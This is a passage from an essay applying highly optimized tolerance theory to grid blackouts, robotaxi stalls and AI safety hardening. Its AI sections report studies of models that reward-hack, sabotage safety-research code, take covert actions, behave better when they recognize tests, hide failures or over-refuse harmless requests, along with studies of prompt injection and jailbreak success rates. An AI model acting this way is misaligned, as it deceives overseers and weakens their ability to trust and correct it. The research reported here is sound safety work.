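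Operators' efforts to damp the oscillations also contributed. Reducing exports and reconnecting lines left the lines more lightly loaded. Some shunt reactors were off because voltage had dipped during the oscillations, and operators had to switch them back on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected. The operators damped the oscillations but worsened another problem, though nothing in the panel's account suggests that this tradeoff was unavoidable. Automatic switching could have brought the reactors back much faster.

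The grid's last line of defence was a system that automatically cuts off customers when generation falls short of demand and frequency drops. It worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had reached the same conclusion about its own defence systems. Of the three failures, this is the clearest example of the sensitivity claim, because the defences protected against a familiar kind of disturbance but not this one.

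High voltage was a known problem, however. Slides by EPRI (2025), an electric power research institute, include counts of hours with high voltage and of plants that overvoltage protection had disconnected. For many years Spain had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but it had not used this capability and planned to start in late 2025. Conventional plants often absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, with no financial penalty. The grid was therefore far from the best design its existing equipment allowed. Better use of that equipment could have made the grid safer without an equivalent loss elsewhere.

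Spain's voltage limits are closer to the tradeoff in HOT. The rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main transmission network, compared with 420 in the harmonized European range. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to the same 435 kilovolts. A wider operating range gives operators more freedom on ordinary days but leaves less margin before plants start to disconnect. The panel recommended the narrower European range.

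Twenty days later, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), overvoltage protection disconnected the transformers between the 400-kilovolt network and the 110-kilovolt network that supplied all customers. The planners' analysis had found that power flows would remain secure after the loss of any single component, but it had also predicted excessive voltage throughout the country's 400-kilovolt network. The operator knew that voltage rose on spring and autumn nights and had already adjusted the transformers' protection, but these precautions were inadequate.

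### What case reports leave out

These cases show that protective mechanisms can cause or spread a large failure, but not whether the mechanisms do more harm than good, because nobody writes a comparable report when protection works. CrowdStrike's analysis does not include the number of attacks that its rapid updates stopped, and the Iberian panel did not count the ordinary faults that the same defence systems contained.

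Suppose a network faces 100 attacks and 5 faulty updates a year, each of which would cause an outage without protection. Security software stops 99 of the attacks but causes one outage itself, so outages fall from 105 to 7. Someone reading the reports of those seven outages would learn that the software caused one of them, but not that it prevented 99 others. This is the same selection effect as the suppression bias in wildfires.

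It also complicates broader surveys of outages. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, finds that software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused more of the year's major incidents than cyberattacks did. Attacks may be rare on the list because they are a minor threat or because companies defend against them well. The list is also highly selective. IncidentHub, which monitors online services, counted 4,723 outages at 86 cloud providers in the first half of 2026 alone, though this includes minor ones.

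Hindsight creates another bias. After the CrowdStrike failure, the importance of the 21st input is obvious, but beforehand the mismatch was one of many possible faults in a large program. The records of high voltage in Spain look like a clear warning for the same reason. To judge how clear it was, one would need to know how many other worrying trends grid operators were following, and how many of those led to no failure.

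The investigators were not fully independent. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare investigated their own failures, and Red Eléctrica had a member on the Iberian panel, although experts from unaffected operators led it. Measurements were also incomplete. Digital Substation notes that Spain and Portugal had too few of the instruments needed to reconstruct the oscillations fully, and North Macedonia's operator had lost access to its central archive of grid data in April.

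The Iberian panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation, so that they can find faulty settings before a major failure. This would help with the selection problem. If operators also recorded how often plants stayed connected through similar voltages, researchers could estimate the protection's failure rate, instead of studying only the day it failed everywhere.

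## Experiments on AI models trained against known failures

Experiments on AI models can provide the comparison that case reports lack. Researchers can copy a model, train the copy against a known failure, and give the copy and the original the same tests. If the training has made the copy more fragile in some other way, it should do worse than the original on tests for that weakness.

These experiments provide evidence about the sensitivity claim, but little about the other two. They mostly measure how often models fail rather than how much harm each failure does, so they cannot show whether the distribution of harm has a heavy tail. They also test each model at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones later.

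### How well HOT's assumptions fit AI training

At least two writers have applied HOT to AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) used Carlson and Doyle's ideas in a blog post to explain why AI systems are so hard to test. On this account, each mechanism that makes a system more robust also makes it more complex, which adds new ways to fail. Raginsky applies HOT more directly in *The Art of the Realizable*, a newsletter on machine learning and control. The essay *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025) argues that intensive training on human feedback forces AI assistants into a "HOT state". It compares the assistants' fluent conversation to the Internet's simple interfaces, which hide great complexity and are open to hijacking.

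Neither writer tests the idea. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) draws on complex systems theory more generally and warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. The link between HOT and AI therefore remains an analogy, and its value depends on how closely AI training matches the assumptions of the HOT models.

The PLR model assumes a fixed budget, so resources used to protect against one event are unavailable for another. AI training is also limited. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) allowed each training method they tested about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. But one training example can make several failures rarer, whereas a firebreak protects only the place where it stands. In a separate run, the same researchers used about 2,400 examples to reduce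 ten kinds of failure together in an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. If protection can be shared like this, extra effort on common failures need not reduce protection against rare ones.

A HOT designer also protects more against events that are more likely, while AI developers' efforts depend heavily on what they can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark (a standard test), either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Such failures could still become dangerous in more capable models, but an automated search for better training methods has no measure of them to optimize. The hares in the evolving lattices had similar gaps, because they lost their barriers wherever no spark had landed recently.

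The assumption of risk neutrality fits less well. Developers often train a model on the worst version of an input within some range rather than an average one. Chen and colleagues scored each training method by the geometric mean of its improvements on several benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. A method that closes 50% on all three has a geometric mean of 50%, so it ranks higher despite its lower ordinary average. Scoring methods this way is a step toward the risk-averse designs that Newman and colleagues call COLD, but it protects only against failures that the benchmarks include.

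Finally, the basic HOT models assume fixed risks, but AI models meet new users and tasks. Attackers also look for their weakest points, which is worse than a random change in the risks. In the three-event example of the PLR model, an attacker who could choose the event would cause a loss of 12 every time under the tuned division, compared with 2 under the equal one. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for "antifragile" AI safety, responds by proposing deliberate stress tests in simulated or small-scale settings, where a system can fail without lasting harm and improve as a result.

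### Telling weak protection from a cost

When a hardened model fails a test it did not train on, the hardening may have caused the failure or just not prevented it. Suppose a model fails 20% of tests of both a known kind and a held-out kind, and hardening cuts the failure rate on the known kind to 2%. The failure rate on the held-out kind could then rise, stay at 20%, or fall.

| Held-out failure rate after hardening | Interpretation |
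|---|---|
| 12% | The protection carries over in part |
| 20% | The protection does not carry over |
| 30% | The hardening has made the model worse in this respect |

Only an increase in the rate would be the kind of tradeoff that HOT describes. If the rate falls to 12% or stays at 20%, the hardened model is at least as safe as before on both tests.

In the forest model, even a badly tuned layout lost fewer trees than a forest without firebreaks. But an unhardened AI model is closer to the equal division of resources in the PLR model than to a forest without firebreaks, because earlier training has usually given it some resistance to many kinds of failure. If hardening took resources away from preventing the held-out failures, those failures would become more common than they were before hardening.

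Hardening a model against known failures can raise the share of held-out failures among those that remain, just by removing the known ones. A larger share is therefore not enough to show that hardening made the model more fragile to held-out failures. Suppression bias similarly raises the share of severe wildfires by removing milder ones.

### Image classifiers

The oldest evidence comes from programs that recognize images. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, developers produce such inputs during training and teach the model to answer them correctly.

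In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined how well standard defences, which train models against small changes to individual pixels, protect against other kinds of alteration. The current version of their benchmark includes eighteen of these. Robustness to the standard changes was a poor guide to robustness against the others, and some alternative training methods did better on them than the standard ones.

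That result shows that protection carries over imperfectly. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun, Brown and colleagues (2019) tested hardened models on a set of photographs in 100 classes, using 32 attacks of five types. They found that robustness against one type did not always bring robustness against another and sometimes reduced it. The result depended on the size of the alterations, so a test at a single size could be misleading.

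Tramèr, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on another kind of altered image. A hardened model learns to ignore changes below a certain size, but some changes that small alter what an image shows. The researchers made small alterations that changed an image's class in the judgment of human viewers, while the hardened model kept its old answer. Some models were mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer after such changes, so they were certain to misclassify these images.

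This is one of the best matches in AI research to HOT's sensitivity claim. The designers assumed that small changes never matter, and the model became worse in exactly the cases where that assumption was false. The remedy is similar to the one in the forest models. A designer can demand less invariance and accept weaker protection against ordinary adversarial examples.

Hardening can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organization FAR.AI, calls this a "robustness tax" and gives DensePure, then a leading defence with mathematical guarantees, as one example. DensePure classified 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, which models without such defences had done four years earlier. The best ordinary model scored 91%. DensePure's guaranteed accuracy was 77.8% for extremely small alterations and 54.6%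 for alterations three times as large, which people still could not see.

The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with protection corresponds to the trees lost to make room for a firebreak. This loss does not by itself make the model more fragile to new kinds of failure.

Yang, Rashtchian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent. They found that in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Defences usually train against changes of up to 0.031, about a seventh of that distance. A classifier could therefore label every image in the set correctly, even after any change within the 0.031 limit.

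Yang and colleagues proved that such classifiers exist and blamed the tradeoff on training methods. Some methods did not make the model's output change smoothly enough, while others generalized poorly from training images to new ones. Combining robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalization.

The proof does not show how to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new images, and it does not contradict the 2020 experiment by Tramèr and colleagues. Yang and colleagues measured distances between the images in a data set, while the altered images in the 2020 experiment lay between those images, where the true class can change. The tradeoff that Tramèr and colleagues found arises when developers demand too much invariance, so it need not occur at every level of protection.

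Theorists have also looked for the source of fragility in ordinary training. University of Iowa (2026) describes a paper that attributes adversarial fragility to feature compression, in which a trained network effectively uses only a small subset of the meaningful features in its input. Ziqing Lu, one of the lead researchers, calls the fragility a mathematical consequence of this compression. If so, networks are fragile before anyone hardens them, and the result does not imply that hardening makes them more fragile.

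Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, reach a more specific conclusion about training. They study an idealized form of very wide networks that learn a function from $n$ noisy examples. The function has $d$ inputs and smoothness $s$, where a larger $s$ means a smoother function. An adversary may then move each new input by a distance of up to $r$. The smallest error that any learning method can guarantee is proportional to

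$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which exists because the function changes over the distance $r$. If $s$ and $d$ are both 2 and $r$ is 0.1, the first term is 0.01. The second is also 0.01 with 1,000 examples but only 0.0001 with a million, so further data eventually makes little difference.

Hou and colleagues prove that ordinary training reaches this best possible rate if it stops early. If training continues until the network fits its noisy examples exactly, the adversarial error grows without limit. They also show that a method's average error can shrink toward zero as data accumulates while its adversarial error is infinite. As in HOT, good average performance can coexist with extreme fragility, but here the fragility comes from fitting the data too closely rather than from protecting against something else. They cite work by Fu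 and Wang (2025) in which adversarial training reduced adversarial robustness when it went on too long.

### Faults inside a hardened network

A forest designed to limit fires can fail if trees grow in the firebreaks, as well as if sparks land in unexpected places. Damage to a neural network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is like trees growing in the firebreaks. On specialized low-power chips, manufacturing defects or wear can leave some weights stuck at zero.

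Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested whether adversarial training affects how well a network tolerates failed weights. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some of them adversarially, and then set more and more weights to zero. Before any weights failed, the adversarially trained networks correctly classified about 98% of ordinary images and about 91% of images altered by the stronger of two attacks. As more weights failed, their accuracy on ordinary images began to drop sooner than that of the other networks, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

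Here hardening made a held-out failure worse, which is the kind of tradeoff that HOT describes. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes to a position that is ideal for resisting altered images but that damaged weights easily disturb. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They also cite an earlier study that found hardened networks of a simpler type were more sensitive to weight changes.

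The evidence is still weak. Each result is an average over five runs, and the runs varied widely at moderate fault rates. With 40% of weights stuck at zero, the hardened networks averaged 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the average is uncertain by tens of points. The hardened networks also trained for five more rounds than the ordinary ones, so a fairer comparison would give the ordinary networks five extra rounds without adversarial examples.

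A second part of the experiment raises doubts about the simple explanation that hardening uses up a network's spare capacity. If it does, hardened networks should tolerate faults less well after pruning, which means removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. But when Dangarikar and Merkel pruned 40% of the weights from some hardened networks, those networks still averaged 94% accuracy after 40% of the remaining weights failed. They then had about 36% of their original weights, while the unpruned networks that averaged 70% accuracy still had 60%. More severe pruning brought the average back down to 72%, and the large variation between runs makes all these differences uncertain.

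### Defended Go programs

Go is a favourable setting for hardening an AI system because the rules never change, the program has a single goal, and the strongest programs play far better than any human. Even so, researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that other Go programs had the same weakness.

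Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One trained the program on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the weakness. Another alternated between training new opponents and training the program to beat them. The third replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some defences worked against known opponents, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat the defended program. The new opponents won roughly 80% to 90% of their games.

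The new opponents mostly exploited variants of the original weakness. HOT would suggest strong protection where the designers had put their effort and new fragility elsewhere. Here the protection was too narrow to cover even the known weakness. This looks more like incomplete learning than a tradeoff.

The experiment could hardly have detected a HOT-like tradeoff, because the undefended program already lost 97% of its games against a specialized opponent, leaving almost no room for a defended one to do worse. A better measure would be how much computing power an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. If hardening raises that amount, it provides useful protection even when a determined attacker eventually succeeds.

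### Chat training and agentic tasks

Language models raise a different problem because developers often train them in one kind of situation and use them in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not directly rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases.

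The researchers next applied ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterward the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, which required a series of actions with tools. The researchers did not report that the training made this misbehaviour worse, so the experiment does not show a HOT-like tradeoff. It does show how safety training can mislead evaluators, since someone who used only chat-like tests would have judged the model safe.

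The remedies also suggest that more protection in one setting did not have to mean less in the other. Three measures reduced the misbehaviour: more varied safety training, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The last of these weakened the association between cheating and other misbehaviour, which fell by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated.

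Safety training might also cause harm when circumstances change and the usual safe action becomes dangerous. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested eleven safety-trained models in this situation, and most still chose the normally safe action. Ten of the eleven showed full comprehension of the new information, so misunderstanding does not explain their behaviour. Nine capable models from developers other than Anthropic treated the new information as attempted manipulation in only 2 of 73 cases, whereas Claude did so in 67% of cases.

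This pattern closely resembles the sensitivity claim. A model learns in training that an action is safe and keeps choosing it when the assumption behind that lesson no longer holds. However, comparing safety-trained models with each other cannot show that safety training is the cause. Researchers would have to test versions of the models without that training in the same situations. Those versions might adapt better, but they might also ignore safety in both the usual and the changed circumstances.

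### Drift in behaviour that training leaves open

A held-out failure can also increase by chance. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They therefore consider standard tests insufficient to show that widely used general systems are safe.

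*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) measured how often models admitted that they had failed to solve a task. Across runs that differed only in technical settings, the models solved between 33% and 46% of tasks but disclosed between 19% and 85% of their failures. Disclosure also varied widely across runs that started from the same half-trained model and differed only in the random choices in the rest of training.

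The researchers repeated the test with the phrase "Thanks for the question" to see whether this instability was specific to admitting failure. When training did not clearly specify when to use the phrase, its frequency varied from run to run. An explicit rule could make such behaviour highly reproducible. The variation therefore depends on how clearly training specifies a behaviour, rather than on the behaviour itself.

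Variation from technical settings complicates every comparison of a hardened model with an unhardened one. Suppose a hardened model discloses 30% of its failures and an unhardened model discloses 60%. The hardening could have halved the rate, but both values are well within the range that technical settings alone can produce. Researchers need several training runs of each kind to tell whether hardening caused the difference. HOT-like fragility should also make a held-out failure more common across repeated runs, whereas drift can make it either more or less common.

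### Covert actions in held-out tests

Some experiments have found that protection carries over very well to situations outside the training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its users or developers. They trained models to consult a written set of principles in their reasoning before acting, then tested them on 26 held-out evaluations with more than 180 environments in total.

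| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about 30-fold on tests not used in training. This counts strongly against the idea that hardening generally moves failures from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. If it did, covert actions should have become more common in a large share of these environments, and the overall rate could not have fallen so far.

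The training did not eliminate covert actions, and the researchers found more misbehaviour when they searched for it specifically. In a separate test, they gave a model a hidden goal and then applied the same training, which largely but not completely stopped the model from pursuing the goal.

The main doubt is that some of the improvement may come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. Their written reasoning often showed that they recognized a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being evaluated than if they did not. Suppose a model acts covertly in 0.1% of situations that it recognizes as tests and 3% of those that it does not. If it recognizes 90% of the evaluations, the measured rate is about 0.4%, but the rate in ordinary use could be several times higher. Even 3% would be better than 13%, but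 comparing 0.4% with 13% would greatly overstate the improvement.

### Ten measured failures

Chen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that hardening works. They used AI agents to search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with harmful requests. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, then tried to improve on them. The researchers also held out a benchmark that the agents never saw.

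For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the known benchmarks also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the original models in nearly all tests with Petri, a program that generates new scenarios and converses with a model to elicit bad behaviour.

The gains were often smaller outside the known benchmarks. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on the known benchmarks. Petri scores conversations from 1 to 10, with lower scores for safer behaviour. The winning method scored 5.7 and a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, so the winner closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. Prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, improved much more, from 7.8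 to 2.1. The winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, so part of its advantage on the known benchmarks was probably luck, which would not help it on new tests.

Chen and colleagues also tested methods from different points in the ranking, a small test of whether more tuning creates more fragility. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 in the Petri conversations and the winner scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 2.5 and 2.1. The extra optimization in the best methods brought little further safety in new scenarios, but there was no clear sign that it did harm. With only four methods for each of two failures, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

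### Training against one benchmark or several

HOT predicts that concentrating protection on a narrow set of risks will leave a system vulnerable to others. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they let some agents optimize for a single benchmark instead of several.

In the prompt injection version, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it trained against. On two other benchmarks of the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means the hardened model did worse than the original, although this was one team's result on one benchmark.

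They then ran a larger version with harmful requests, in which three teams of eight agents each optimized for a different benchmark.

| Benchmark that the team optimized for | Share of the gap closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner improved on one of these benchmarks and got worse on the other two. Narrow hardening therefore produced large gains on the chosen test but almost no net gain elsewhere.

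These losses are the study's best evidence for a HOT-like penalty, but they are small and depend on which benchmarks one compares. The main experiments show that developers can largely avoid the problem by training against several benchmarks. In the PLR model, spreading protection more evenly reduces performance on the risks the designer expected. Chen and colleagues did not report how much the broader training reduced performance on each individual benchmark, so their results do not show whether AI developers face the same tradeoff.

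Training on a single benchmark more clearly reduced usefulness. A model can score well on tests of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything, just as the empty lattice in the forest model has no fires because it has no trees. Chen and colleagues therefore screened out methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% required for acceptance.

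### Costs that the search filtered out

The methods that Chen and colleagues accepted also had a drawback, though a less extreme one. They rejected a method only if it clearly reduced general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each fall could have been chance by itself, because the tests could not reliably detect a change of less than about 11 to 13 points. But if the results were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Some of the methods used the same original model, so the results were not fully independent, but the consistent direction suggests a real loss.

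Training a model against one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Africa and Mani (2026) that consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way when someone rephrases a request or adds pressure to it, can strengthen bad tendencies the model already has. When they trained the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. In about 60 hours, the AI agent tried more than 50 solutions and reached a safety score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released after full training.

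Discarding every method with a visible side effect makes the resulting model safer, but it also removes the evidence needed to judge how common HOT-like side effects are. The selected method will have no visible side effects whether one of fifty methods had them or forty did. The filter also cannot remove methods that worsen a failure outside the ten.

The held-out benchmarks do not fill this gap, because Chen and colleagues chose each one to involve the same mechanism as the known benchmarks. For deception, they wanted new situations in which a model lies under pressure, and they excluded tests in which it lies because someone told it to. This was a sensible way to test whether a fix works beyond its training examples, but HOT's warning is mainly about failures with a different cause. To test that warning, researchers could harden one model against a few failures and another against many,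 with the same amount of training, and compare both with the original on failures that neither had trained against.

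## Rare failures of AI systems in use

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed language models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Some failures may therefore be too rare to appear in tests but still happen often in use.

Whether such failures are heavy-tailed depends on what one measures: the chance that a given query causes a failure, the number of people a failure affects, or the harm it does. A system can have a heavy tail in one of these but not the others. For example, a chatbot might be a thousand times more likely to err on some questions than on others, even if no error wastes more than a minute of anyone's time.

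### Failures missing from 1,000 tests

Suppose a model fails at random on one query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of finding no failures, while a billion uses would produce about 100,000 failures. Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, about one such test in twenty would find no failures, and a billion uses would produce 3 million.

This gap between testing and use can occur without a heavy tail, since every query in the example is equally risky. The average failure rate would be the same if one query in 10,000 always caused a failure and the rest never did. A billion varied uses would again produce about 100,000 failures, but anyone who found one of the bad queries could repeat the failure at will.

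Jones and colleagues measure where a model lies between these extremes. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000, the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a single test would probably miss the unwanted behaviour.

Their method forecasts the riskiest query in a large deployment from the riskiest ones in a small test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions

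$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-c}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants $A$ and $c$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In a hypothetical case, the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the riskiest query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
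|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries, they forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. This fell to 72% over a wider range of test and deployment sizes. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because checking for every possible harmful answer takes much more computing.

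They compared the method with a log-normal distribution fitted to all the test queries. The log-normal underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. When they forecast how often very risky queries would occur, the log-normal was off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, and their method by a factor of six or seven. Malamud and colleagues' plan to estimate large wildfires from small ones has a similar weakness.

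Risk can also accumulate over many queries that are each nearly safe. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the total risk was high although no single query was likely to cause a failure.

The formula's power law differs from the heavy tail of HOT because it describes the logarithm of a probability, which can never exceed 1, and because the formula treats every failure as equally bad. The experiments also extrapolate by a factor of at most about a thousand, so the last row of the table, which extrapolates by a factor of a million, is far outside the range tested.

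A more important limit is that the forecast assumes test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It is suited to dangers like the sparks that killed the hares in the evolving lattices, which were rare but came from the usual distribution. It does not account for a change in the distribution, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge could happen if attackers adapt their queries to the model or people start using it in new settings.

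### Power laws over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. Earlier researchers let models make many attempts at each of a set of mathematical problems, or let attackers make many attempts at each of a set of harmful requests. In most cases, the share of tasks on which every attempt failed fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why this is surprising and where the power law comes from.

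If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$. This chance falls exponentially as $k$ grows, which Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed for individual tasks. The power law appears only in the average over tasks, because tasks with a very small $p$ remain unsolved long after the others.

The table compares two hypothetical sets of tasks. In one, every task has a 50% chance of success per attempt. In the other, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the average share still unsolved after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$.

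| Attempts per task | Unsolved, all tasks equally hard | Unsolved, difficulty spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Less than 1 in $10^{29}$ | 1% |
| 999 | Practically none | 0.1% |

A single attempt per task cannot distinguish the two sets. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of tasks with success chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts eventually falls as $k^{-b}$. Under mild conditions, the converse is also true. The set with evenly spread success chances is the case $b = 1$.

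The rule also explains the exception of one small model, Llama 3 8B, on which attacks succeeded faster than any power law would allow. No requests were especially resistant on that model, since attackers could get past its safeguards on every request within the permitted number of attempts.

This mechanism needs neither optimization nor a critical state. It resembles the mixtures that Manning and colleagues used to fill in the tail of the cuts model, in which pooling different cases produces a power law. Benchmark designers also deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that researchers pay more attention to results that follow a power law. A power law over attempts is therefore no evidence that a model is in a HOT state.

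The same mathematics applies to the search for faults in a system. A fault that affects one use in 100 will almost certainly appear in 1,000 tests, but one that affects one use in 10,000 probably will not. Developers who fix whatever they find will be left mainly with rare faults, so further testing will find fewer and fewer faults. The system fails less often than before, but rare faults account for a larger share of the remaining failures, as in suppression bias.

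### Easy questions and consistent answers

Language models can also be unreliable on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

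Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more relevant to an automated process that makes the same kind of judgment thousands of times with nobody checking.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. The benchmark also treats a miscounted mug like any other mistake, so it measures how often models fail but not how much harm the failures do. It does not connect the errors to hardening either. Kelly and colleagues blame the way developers evaluate models, since common benchmarks reward solving a hard problem once and can hide unreliability on easy ones.

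### Robotaxis in a blackout

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the average number of failures but does not show whether they happen one at a time or all at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped abruptly before the dark signals, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

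Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send requests to the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that the blackout produced more of these requests than its staff could handle. The company eventually directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reports the company's claim that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day.

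SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reported in its account of a March 2026 public hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire itself. The 1,500 figure is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, unless it includes some cars more than once.

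The request for confirmation is a sensible safeguard for one car at one broken light. Its weakness is that all the cars share the same staff. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive five. If a blackout raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. At 19 requests a minute, there would be hardly any backlog. The overvoltage protection in the Iberian blackout had a similar flaw.

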